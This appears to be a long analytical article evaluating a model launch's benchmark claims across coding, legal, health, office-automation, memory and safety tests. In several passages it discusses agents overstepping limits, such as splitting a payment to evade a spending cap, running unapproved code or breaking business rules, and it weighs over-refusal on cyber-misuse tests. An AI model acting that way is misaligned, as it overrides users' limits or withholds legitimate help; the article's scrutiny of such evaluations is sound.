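The row makes more sense as a test of products. A programmer who subscribes to Muse Code, Codex or Claude Code gets a model and a harness together, and cares whether the combination finishes the job. Full is available only through Muse Code, so its performance in a neutral harness would be of little practical use to a subscriber. But a product comparison should also include cost and time, and the row gives only a percentage. An agent that finishes 57% of its projects may be a worse buy than one that finishes 46% if it takes four times as long.

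A company that wants to build its own agent on the Meta Model API can't use Full and might not use Muse Code, so the 57.5% comes from a different model and possibly a different harness. Muse Wonder's 78.8% on DeepSWE is more relevant, provided that Meta used mini-SWE-agent as it had in September.

Other developers' scores have the same problems. Five weeks before the launch, Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained that developers publish agent scores with too little information about the harness, prompts and tools. Marie didn't believe that Muse Spark 1.3 was the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1, as the September figures implied. DeepSWE scores now also come from several kinds of set-up. Moonshot ran its Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code and reported 75.5%, while Alibaba's Qwen team tried two harnesses and published the higher score.

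### Other coding results

Meta's remaining coding rows include the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis. It rates agents, so it is closer to a product comparison than to DeepSWE's public leaderboard. Artificial Analysis has tested coding agents this way before, running the earlier version of DeepSWE with each provider's own harness, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0*. Those scores shouldn't be ranked with the ones from mini-SWE-agent, even though the tasks are the same.

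Snorkel AI's LibraryDesignBench is an outside check on the rivals' order. Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%, then Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and Astra with 45.1%. Opus 5.5 also leads Astra by about four points in Meta's SWE-Marathon row, but the two are level on DeepSWE. These results don't strongly support a fixed order among the three leading companies' coding models.

*Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests how well agents build on their own earlier code. DeepSWE doesn't test this, because each of its tasks starts from code that people wrote. *Multi-step SWE* gives agents chains of five to 15 large requests on one project, so a poor design choice in the first step can cause trouble in the fifth. The strongest of nine frontier models solved only 18.5% of the 69 chains, and 38 chains went unsolved by all nine.

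Low scores like these are partly due to the risk of failure compounding with each step. A model with an independent 79% chance of completing each step would finish a chain of five about 31% of the time and a chain of ten about 9% of the time. This isn't a prediction for Muse Wonder, because the steps in Lin's benchmark aren't DeepSWE tasks. But the same compounding can make a model that passes nearly four-fifths of separate coding tasks unreliable when a developer keeps asking it to extend the same program.

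## Legal, health and office work: Harvey LAB-AA, HealthBench Professional and AutomationBench

In its launch post, Meta lists domain expertise and coding among the Wonder models' strengths and says it tested them on law, finance and health. In Meta's table, Muse Wonder Full came first on the legal benchmark and trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on the health benchmark. Meta names no finance benchmark in the post, and Riley (2026), who goes through the model card's results in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports no finance score either.

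### A legal task from start to finish

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reports that experts wrote all 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task.

One of the public tasks concerns the purchase of a company. The agent receives about 20 files, mostly the company's contracts, along with an internal memo. It must find every change-of-control or assignment clause and write a report for the deal team as a Word document. A change-of-control clause typically lets the other party end the contract, or requires that party's consent, when the company gets a new owner. An assignment clause governs whether a party may transfer the contract to someone else. Before agreeing on a price, the buyer will want to know whether the company's biggest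 customer can end its contract once the sale closes.

Harvey's harness gives the agent tools to read, write and search files and run commands, plus instructions for handling Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. When the agent finishes its report, judge models check it against each criterion separately. The agent completes a task only if the report meets every criterion. In Harvey's first results, frontier models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

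The legal row in Meta's table uses LAB-AA, an outside version. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 private tasks, five from each practice area. Version 1.1 adds a check for hallucinations, statements the source documents don't support. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion.

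The judges are GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. If only two find that a report meets every criterion, the task earns two-thirds of a pass. Artificial Analysis found that the judges hardly favored their own output. OpenAI and Anthropic built two of the three, so any remaining favoritism would more likely have hurt Muse Wonder Full than helped it.

### Full's lead in law

The table below compares the LAB-AA results with those in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which also uses 120 private tasks from Harvey. Both score columns use all-pass scoring, and the "criteria met" column shows average credit.

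| Model | LAB-AA score | Criteria met on LAB-AA | Material hallucinations per task on LAB-AA | HLAB-Vals score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | 23.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | – | – | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | – | 27.1% |

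Artificial Analysis's own leaderboard shows the same 13.1% as Meta's table, so that score belongs to Full and an outside firm produced it. The standard Muse Wonder also beats all three rivals in Meta's table. Riley reports that Astra came closest to Full, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have scored below 8.6%.

With 120 tasks and three judges, there are 360 verdicts. The scores are consistent with one attempt per task, with 47 passing verdicts for Full, 36 for Muse Wonder, 31 for Astra and 15 for Opus 5.5. Full's 8.9-point lead over Opus 5.5 has a standard error of at most 3.6 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its 4.5-point lead over Astra has a standard error of at most 4.0 points, so chance could easily explain it.

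On a task with 60 criteria, Full would miss about three and Astra nearly six, but Full makes about 20 times as many material hallucinations. Lawyers can check Astra's drafts mostly for gaps, but they have to check Full's for false statements as well. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which drafts lawyers preferred, so some lawyers could reasonably choose Astra despite its lower score.

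Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other model in the leaderboard's top 15, but it scores only 8.9% because it hallucinates so often. Muse Wonder Full meets slightly fewer criteria than Spark and makes 63% fewer material hallucinations. Meta's progress in law since September therefore seems to have come from fewer false statements rather than more thorough work.

OpenAI has since overtaken Muse Wonder Full. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores 15.0%, and a legal version called Astra for Law 6.2 scores 20.8%. Both have hallucination rates close to that of the original Astra.

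### Why the same models score twice as much elsewhere

Both Muse models score about twice as high on HLAB-Vals as on LAB-AA, while Astra scores slightly lower on HLAB-Vals. Vals AI uses two judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and passes a task when the model meets every criterion, with no separate hallucination check.

A rough calculation suggests that this check accounts for most of the difference. If Full's 0.62 material hallucinations per task were spread randomly across its reports, about 54% of the reports would contain none. Taking 54% of its HLAB-Vals score gives 12.6%, close to its actual LAB-AA score of 13.1%. The same calculation for Muse Wonder gives 9.8%, and its actual score is 10.0%. Astra hallucinates so rarely that the check should barely lower its score.

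The match is partly luck, since the two evaluators use different judges and harnesses. The calculation also fails for Muse Spark 1.3. If Spark's many hallucinations were spread at random across its reports, it would have to meet every criterion in nearly half the tasks to reach 8.9%. That is far more than any model achieves on HLAB-Vals, so the hallucinations must be concentrated in some of the reports.

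Gemini 4 Argon leads HLAB-Vals but doesn't appear in the LAB-AA top 15, where the lowest score is 6.4%. Either Artificial Analysis has no result for it or it does much worse under LAB-AA's stricter rule. On HLAB-Vals, it leads Muse Wonder by the equivalent of only four tasks, and Muse Wonder leads Muse Wonder Full by one judge's verdict on one task.

The scoring rule matters just as much for a figure Harvey reported in November 2026, when a specially trained version of Muse Spark Open, another Meta model, reached 30.3% all-pass. That is more than double Full's 13.1%, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether Harvey's grading included a hallucination check. The ordinary Muse Spark Open already scores 25.0% on HLAB-Vals, slightly more than Full does there. The special training added about five points if Harvey graded without the check, and much more if Harvey included it.

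Small repairs to a benchmark can change all-pass scores. Before version 1.1 of HLAB-Vals, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. An agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, so if each of the 17 was in a different task, no model could have scored above 86%. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had hidden agents' tracked insertions and deletions in Word documents from the judges.

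On HLAB-Vals, Muse Wonder costs $7.08 per task, compared with $21.38 for Opus 5.5 and $25.46 for Astra. Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5 have the same token prices, but Opus 5.5 uses 31.6 million tokens per task and Muse Wonder uses 11.9 million.

### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's test of how well a model answers medical questions a clinician might ask. Physicians write the criteria for each answer, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful content. GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, grades each answer against these criteria. The score is the points earned as a share of the positive points available.

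Suppose a doctor asks about a patient whose two medicines interact. The rubric gives 10 points for advising the doctor to stop one of them and 6 for recommending a kidney test, and subtracts 8 for a wrong dose. An answer that includes both recommendations and a wrong dose earns 8 of 16 points, or 50%. One that only advises stopping the medicine earns 10, or 63%. Unlike LAB-AA, HealthBench Professional averages partial credit, so an incomplete answer can still score well, and a serious mistake loses points without cancelling the credit for everything else.

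OpenAI also corrects for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so one of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 points. That is nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra's 6.8-point lead over Fable 5.1 in the results from Astra's launch. The correction could move a model that tends to write long answers down several places.

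Physicians' answers, written without AI, scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. Astra scored 63.4 and Fable 56.6, both well above the physicians. These scores don't mean that either model is a better doctor, because the test covers written answers, and a doctor with limited time may leave out points that the rubric rewards.

Opus 5.5 beat Full on this benchmark in Meta's comparison. Riley gives the order but not the scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The order is fairly believable because publishing it went against Meta's interest.

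OpenAI created HealthBench Professional, which could help Astra against Full. An OpenAI model grades the answers and may give higher scores to those written in the style of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also chose the length penalty and knows better than anyone what kind of answer scores well. But these advantages can't easily explain why Full lost to a model from Anthropic, which had no part in designing the test.

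In April, Meta's first Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, another OpenAI health test. It beat every rival in the comparison that Fortune (2026) reported, though it only narrowly beat GPT-5.4. This makes it hard to argue that Meta's models can't do well on OpenAI's health benchmarks. But HealthBench Hard has different questions from HealthBench Professional, so the result doesn't show that Muse Wonder Full should have won there.

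### AutomationBench and its guardrails

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software links business apps so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its version, AutomationBench-AA, as 657 tasks based on real patterns of work on Zapier's platform. The agent works in 40 simulated apps by sending requests to their programming interfaces. A program, rather than a judge model, checks the final state of the apps, for example whether the right record has the right value.

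Each task has objectives to complete and guardrails, or business rules, that the agent must not break. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer, update the sales record, notify the account manager and close the support ticket, and company rules forbid refunds above $500 without approval. The agent scores 75% if it completes three of the four objectives and respects the limit, but zero if it refunds $600 without approval, even if it completes all four.

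This rule affects scores a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of objectives but scores 77.8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* results, so it loses about 16 points to violations. Counting violations alone would be no better. Gemma 3 12B, a small and fairly old model, has among the fewest, probably because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule.

Artificial Analysis introduced the partial credit for individual objectives, and when it added the test to its index, it explained that this was why it used a separate name. An agent that completed three of the four objectives in the refund example would presumably score zero under Zapier's original scoring.

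That difference matters for reading Meta's table. Huxiu labels the office-work scores there AutomationBench-AA, but they don't fit that version:

| Model | Meta's launch table | AutomationBench-AA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.6% | 68–69% |
| Muse Wonder | – | about 68% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 45.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.2% | – |

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Astra at 69% in September, a month before Meta's launch. But Vellum reports that OpenAI gave Astra 41.4% on Zapier's original benchmark, almost exactly the score in Meta's table. Meta's row therefore most likely uses the original scoring, regardless of its label. If so, the row may not come from Artificial Analysis, and Full's lead over Opus 5.5 here is weaker evidence than the lead in law, where the outside source is clear.

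If Meta's row also covers 657 tasks with one run each, Full's 3.8-point lead over Astra has a standard error of 2.7 points. This comparison is more precise than any of the coding ones, but still too uncertain to show that Full is better. Full's lead over Opus 5.5 is about as uncertain.

In its revised index, Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Gemini 4 Argon first on AutomationBench-AA with 78%. It also tested Muse Wonder Full for that index, so Full must have scored lower. Gemini's lead of about ten points over Muse Wonder and Astra is roughly four standard errors, too large to be due to chance. Later Gemini models are also near the top, with Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3%. Meta would probably not have placed first in this row if the table had included a Gemini column, although the change of scoring rule makes this less certain.

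Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember scored 68.1% on AutomationBench-AA, level with Muse Wonder. Ember scores eight points lower on the revised index, so it is unclear how much AutomationBench-AA rewards general ability. Ember's input and output tokens cost one-fortieth as much as Muse Wonder's, so a business that wants an agent for routine office workflows may gain little by paying for Muse Wonder.

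### Ahead in law, behind in health

Full leads in law but trails in health, and the difference in scoring rules can't explain why. LAB-AA uses all-pass scoring and HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, but Full also beats Astra by about five points when the legal tasks are scored with partial credit.

Hallucinations don't seem to explain why an Anthropic model beat Full in health. Full hallucinates often in legal work, and false medical advice can lose points, but Anthropic's models don't appear to hallucinate less. Claude Fable 5.2 makes 0.75 material hallucinations per legal task, more than Full.

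Full may be better at acting as an agent than at answering questions, but the evidence is mixed. The legal task involves many steps and a folder of files, which is the sort of work Meta trained for. However, Opus 5.5 also beat Full on OSWorld V2.1, a test of operating a computer. Full also leads Artificial Analysis's version of GDP.pdf with 33% all-pass, even though models answer those questions without tools, according to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

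LAB-AA and GDP.pdf both involve long professional documents and detailed criteria. A particular strength in careful reading would fit both results, and it would help less with a medical question that comes without long documents. This is only a guess from two benchmarks, and Astra is a point ahead of Full on Surge AI's own GDP.pdf leaderboard. Neither Meta nor the outside evaluators offer an explanation.

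Artificial Analysis's MLCR-AA tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented medical records. A strong score for Full there would suggest that its trouble with HealthBench Professional comes mostly from the test's format rather than its medical subject matter.

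## Meta's internal tests of memory, persistence and safe conduct

Meta wants the Wonder models to work as personal assistants, and in the launch post it names two abilities they need for this. It defines Active Memory as carrying important details about a user from one conversation to another and retrieving them when they are relevant to a task. It defines Active Focus as continuing towards a difficult goal when something goes wrong, by trying another approach or adapting to new information. Active Focus also includes asking for clarification and checking with the user before important actions.

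Making a wedding seating chart, one of Meta's demonstrations, could require both memory and focus. Suppose a user mentions in March that two uncles no longer speak to each other, then asks for a seating plan in June. An assistant with good memory would keep the uncles apart without a reminder. If the venue then removed a table, an assistant with good focus would rework the plan and ask before emailing the new one to the guests.

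Meta measures memory with MemoryBench and focus with FocusBench. Meta also trained the models for these abilities, so the results are harder to interpret than those from DeepSWE or Harvey's legal tasks, which outsiders built.

### What a memory test has to measure

A language model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. Software around the model has to save notes or transcripts and later put the relevant parts back into the context window. An assistant can therefore forget about the uncles because it never saved the remark, because it didn't find the note in June, or because it had the note in its context and didn't use it.

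Many benchmarks test only whether a model can find a fact in a long text. Meta's models were already good at this before Wonder. PyTorchKR reports that the models' score for retrieval from a million-token context rose from 55.5 to 98.1 with Muse Spark 1.3 in September.

*BeyondRetrievalBench*, a test of memory in long texts, distinguishes this kind of lookup from "functional memory", which means using earlier information in a later task. For example, a model can answer "Which of my relatives don't speak?" by lookup, but it needs functional memory to seat the uncles apart when nobody has asked about them.

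Facts also go out of date. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* points out that people change jobs and abandon goals, and that an agent with good scores on older tests may still recommend a restaurant the user gave up weeks ago. It introduces Memora, a benchmark that simulates ten working people whose preferences and plans change over weeks, months and quarters. Memora's developers record what the assistant should know before and after every session, so they can tell whether an answer relies on current or outdated facts.

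### MemoryBench

In Meta's launch table, Muse Wonder leads MemoryBench with 85.6, ahead of the best rival, Claude Opus 5.5, at 81.5. If the maximum is 100, Muse Wonder loses 14.4 points and Opus 5.5 loses 18.5, so Muse Wonder makes about 22% fewer errors. Someone who uses an assistant every day would probably notice the difference if the test resembles everyday use.

It's hard to tell whether it does. An outsider would need to know the number of items, which the model card leaves out, as well as how long the conversations are, whether facts change during them, and what memory software each rival model used. The software could matter a lot. If Meta tested Opus 5.5 with a note-saving tool designed for Muse, some of Opus's errors would come from the tool.

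The Stochastic Parrot ran its own 24-item recall test on Opus 5.5, Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all four models answered every item correctly. This result doesn't rank them, and each could still have a true error rate of up to about 12%. But it does suggest that MemoryBench is harder than simple recall. If Opus 5.5 had only an 81.5% chance of answering each item correctly, its chance of a perfect score would have been less than 1%.

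Meta's two models have almost the same score, four points above Opus 5.5 and Astra, which are also almost level with each other. Full has no advantage here, although it is the stronger Muse model in law and on the Artificial Analysis index, so general ability doesn't explain Meta's lead very well. The lead probably comes from something the two Muse models share, such as training for memory or a test set-up that suits them. Only the training would benefit users, and the averages are consistent with either explanation.

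Developers can buy the top-scoring model, but they may not get the same quality of memory. A company that builds an assistant on the API has to decide what to save and when to retrieve it, and poor decisions could easily lower the score by more than four points.

### FocusBench

*Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes FocusBench as a test of persistence in changing environments. For example, an assistant might be halfway through a booking when the price changes or the website stops responding.

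Persistence is half of what Meta means by Active Focus, and it can conflict with the other half. An agent that tries another route after every failure will finish more jobs, but some obstacles are intentional. If a payment fails because it exceeds the user's spending limit, the agent would be wrong to split it into two smaller payments.

Which behavior scores higher depends on the scoring rule. For example, a test might have 20 jobs, ten with an ordinary obstacle, such as a broken link, and ten with a limit that the agent shouldn't cross without approval.

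| Invented agent | Ordinary obstacles overcome | Limits respected | Jobs finished | Jobs handled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40% | 90% |

Agent A wins easily if the test counts finished jobs but loses clearly if it counts correct handling. A FocusBench score is therefore good news for users only if the test includes obstacles that should make the agent stop, and gives credit for stopping. SWE-Marathon, which Meta also cites as evidence of sustained work, measures whether an agent completes software projects, so it doesn't show whether the agent stops when it should.

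### Results from Meta's own apps

On 6 November, Meta released specialized versions of its existing models, trained with the help of Muse Wonder, in its consumer products Muse and Meta AI. *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* (DoNews, 2026) reports Meta's claims that the new models in Muse forget key information 2.4 times less often and complete 67% more everyday tasks when something unexpected happens.

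Both figures lack a starting rate. Forgetting could have fallen from 24% of cases to 10%, which users would notice at once, or from 2.4% to 1%, which most wouldn't. If completion rose by 67% in relative terms, though, the old models must have completed fewer than 60% of such tasks, because a higher starting rate would put the new rate above 100%.

These comparisons are with Meta's own earlier models, so they don't affect the ranking against Claude, Astra or Gemini. They also cover the specialized models rather than Muse Wonder. If Meta based them on real use, they suggest that its work on memory and focus improved performance in practice as well as on benchmarks.

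### The Personal Superintelligence Index

Meta's Personal Superintelligence Index, which shares its name with the company's long-term goal, combines seven evaluations. Full ranks first on the index.

First place on this index is weaker evidence than first place on an outside one, because Meta chose what to include. Citing both the index and MemoryBench could also count the same result twice. If MemoryBench were one of seven equally weighted parts, Full's 4.0-point lead over Opus 5.5 there would add about 0.6 points to its lead on the index. The index is more useful as a guide to what Meta is trying to build than as a separate reason to rank Full above its rivals.

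### Safe conduct

Better memory makes safe conduct more important. An assistant that remembers a user's diagnosis can use it to plan meals, but can also mention it in an email to the user's landlord. A memory test that measures only whether the assistant retrieves details won't detect that mistake. Pogorelec reports that Meta trained the Wonder models not to share private information without permission and to refuse requests that would help someone do harm.

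Meta's launch charts on agent safety compare how often models run unapproved code and how often they mishandle personal information. As with rule violations on AutomationBench, a low rate may only mean that an agent got little done. Suppose agent A finishes 90 of 100 jobs and runs unapproved code three times, while agent B finishes 30 of 100 and runs it twice. B has the lower rate per job attempted, but it has one incident for every 15 jobs finished, compared with one for every 30 for A.

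Rare events also take many trials to measure. A tester would need about 580 separate trials of each model to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 4% by two standard errors. The harness could also affect the results, since a coding tool that blocks unapproved commands would make any model inside it look careful.

Meta published a chart of refusals for what it calls the Cyber Misuse Refusal Benchmark, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal rate and be useless to people who defend networks. Meta says the Wonder models support defensive work such as finding flaws in code, so a fair test would also count how often they help with legitimate requests.

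Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports both sides of this trade-off. Among the models Anthropic tested as agents, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless security tasks and dual-use ones (those that can help attackers as well as defenders), but it refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the results reflect the model more than the software around it. The results are self-reported, but Anthropic had little to gain from publishing the low refusal rate.

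Meta calls Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date", which compares it only with Meta's earlier models. In the model card, Meta also assesses the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical and biological misuse, and of people losing control of AI systems. Meta couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, the models would reach its "high" threshold for chemical and biological misuse. PyTorchKR notes that before release Meta added protections, including classifiers that detect dangerous requests. With these in place, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas.

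Those ratings can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic uses a different scale. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 as having the capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones.

Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". Its full report on the first Muse Spark also came after release. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, 20 days after that model came out. People who bought Muse Wonder on its first day had only the shorter card. Pogorelec reports that Meta advises having a person confirm any action the agent can't undo, which is sensible in the meantime. The advice also implies that developers shouldn't rely on the model to check in without being made to.

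Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench offers a limited outside check on conduct, because an agent scores zero on any task where it breaks a business rule. Muse Wonder scores about 68%, so it can't have broken a rule in more than about 32% of the tasks. The limit is similar for Astra and 22% for Gemini 4 Argon. The true rates are probably much lower, since agents also lose points for unfinished work. The scores therefore don't show that Gemini breaks rules least often of the three, but they don't support that claim for Muse Wonder either.

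### How much a developer's own test is worth

Meta chose the tests of memory and focus, ran them, and trained its models for the abilities they measure. Each of these can inflate its models' lead.

A company that builds several tests can publish only the ones it wins. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on five independent tests, and the gap on each has a standard error of three points. On average, the developer's model will lead by about 3.5 points on its best test, which is close to Meta's lead on MemoryBench. Meta did publish six rows that Opus 5.5 wins, so it doesn't hide every loss, but outsiders can't know how many internal tests it left out.

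Meta ran the tests itself and may not have tuned rival models well, as the model card acknowledges. It is harder to judge whether training gave Muse an unfair advantage. Meta should train for memory, because users want an assistant that remembers well. But if the same team writes both the training tasks and the test, the two may share a format, such as the way they date old conversations. Muse would then have had practice with that format that Claude never got, even if no test questions leaked.

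In April 2025, Meta also faced the more serious charge of training an earlier model on test questions. An executive replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can't check MemoryBench for signs of leaked questions, as they can with a public benchmark.

Meta's best defense of its internal tests is that public ones may not measure what it wants to improve. Papers from outside Meta, including *Memora* and *BeyondRetrievalBench*, make much the same complaint. Private questions are also less likely to end up in the training data of later models. Artificial Analysis keeps its legal tasks private too, although it has no model to promote.

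This is a good reason to build MemoryBench, but not to rely on it alone. *EverMemBench* (2026) came out in February, eight months before the launch, with 2,400 questions. It tests whether a model can recall details and whether it can infer what a person is like from long conversations without looking up a stored profile. It isn't ideal for testing a personal assistant because its group conversations involve about 38 people on average, and Memora's changing individuals are closer to what Meta describes. But at MemoryBench's score levels, a 4.1-point lead on 2,400 pass-or-fail questions would be almost four standard errors, and on a public test it would be much more convincing than the lead Meta has.

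MemoryBench is reasonable evidence that both Muse models are good at remembering users, but weak evidence that they are better at it than Opus 5.5 or Astra. It has no score for Gemini.

### What Meta could release

Meta could fix part of this without revealing any questions by publishing the number of items, the scoring rule and which items each model got right. Suppose MemoryBench has 300 items, including 24 that only Muse Wonder got right and 12 that only Opus 5.5 got right. The four-point gap would then have a standard error of 2.0 points, just small enough for the lead to count as evidence. With only the averages, readers would estimate a standard error of 3.0 points.

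A sample of complete test items would let outsiders judge whether the test resembles real use. Full traces of what each model saved, retrieved and answered would help even more. If Opus 5.5 confused the uncles, a trace would show whether the model ignored the note or the memory software never returned it. Anthropic could then say whether Meta's set-up was fair.

The strongest check would be to give the private questions to an outside evaluator and let each developer choose the settings for its own model. For the safety charts, Meta would also need to publish its rules for approved code and proper handling of personal data, along with the share of jobs each model finished. Traces matter too, because an agent that asked for permission and one that got stuck can both have no recorded violations.

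## The Artificial Analysis index at launch and after its October revision

The last row of Meta's table is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which, unlike MemoryBench, has an outside evaluator. Artificial Analysis' home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, compared 644 models in September. The company runs every model in the same harness, called Stirrup, for several of the agent tests, so differences in the surrounding software matter less than in Meta's SWE-Marathon row.

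Two weeks after Meta's launch, Artificial Analysis changed which tests its composite index includes and how much each one counts. Muse Wonder went from one point behind GPT-6 Astra to 13 points behind.

### The launch ranking

Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 of its index on 7 September, and that version was in use at Meta's launch. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs with their index scores, was still recording version 4.3.2 on 24 October. According to Chen, Muse Wonder Full was tied for second with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day after the launch, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each had 53, one point ahead of Muse Wonder.

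Version 4.3 of the index averaged ten evaluations, of which GDPval-AA suited Meta's models particularly well. It uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. In one task, the model draws a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. Graders compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and the results determine the models' Elo ratings, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

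In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rated Opus 5.5 at 1866 and Muse Wonder Full at 1857, each with a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two were effectively tied. Muse Wonder was eighth with 1770. No OpenAI model made the top 15, where the lowest rating was 1730, so Full led every OpenAI model by at least 127 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Full's work to any OpenAI model's at least about two-thirds of the time.

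### What changed in version 5

Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its index on 27 October. It dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), and added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. The index now has nine evaluations in four groups, each counting for a quarter of the total.

| Group | Evaluation | Weight | Private | Leader in October |
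| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra |
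| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (revised) | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Evaluations with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index. CritPt consists of research-level physics problems. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and penalizes made-up answers, and HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 very hard academic questions.

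**FrontierCode 2.0** comes from Cognition, a company that builds coding agents. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* criticizes earlier coding benchmarks for checking only whether code works, and cites experiments by the research group METR in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. FrontierCode therefore tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version that used hidden tests and a rubric that maintainers wrote, covering correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero.

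Opus 5.5 leads with 46%, followed by Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Sonnet 5.5 with 42% each. These scores are much lower than those on DeepSWE. DeepSWE tests only what a program does, so a model can do well on it with code that a maintainer would send back.

**Terminal-Bench-Science** has 70 research workflows from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Researchers in those fields built it with the Terminal-Bench team. The agent works in a terminal, and a task passes only if all its tests pass. Astra scored 63% in Artificial Analysis's runs, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 59% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 58%.

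The leading models score slightly higher in their own developers' harnesses. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard, Astra scored 68.1% in Codex and Opus 5.5 scored 63.3% in Claude Code, each with a margin of error of about three points. The margins appear to be based on counting three attempts at each of 70 tasks as 210 separate tasks. Astra's standard error could be as high as 5.6 points, so its lead over Opus 5.5 is uncertain. Fable 5.1 scored 40% in Claude Code, 28 points behind Astra, which is too large a gap for any plausible error to explain.

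**GDP.pdf** was already in version 4.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as 100 PDF files with 4,592 pages and 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 criteria per question. The model answers in a single turn and passes a question only if it meets every criterion. *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives an example in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had to identify which types of an inherited connective-tissue disorder involve a particular gene. The model met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate type.

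Full's 33% on *GDP.pdf* put it first in October, but its lead over Astra was tiny at best, since Artificial Analysis had measured Astra at 33.2% in September. GPT-6.1 Sol is ahead of both, with 35%, on the leaderboard run by Surge AI, which created the benchmark. The benchmark has a 5% weight in the index, so even a ten-point lead would add only half an index point.

### From one point behind to 13

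The two versions use different scales, so Muse Wonder's fall from 52 to 44 doesn't mean the model got worse. Comparing each model with Astra on the same version is safer.

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Gap to Astra, 4.3 | Gap to Astra, 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | +5 | +1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | 0 | −7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 50 | 0 | −7 |
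| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or less | +3 | −7 or worse |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 | −1 | −13 |

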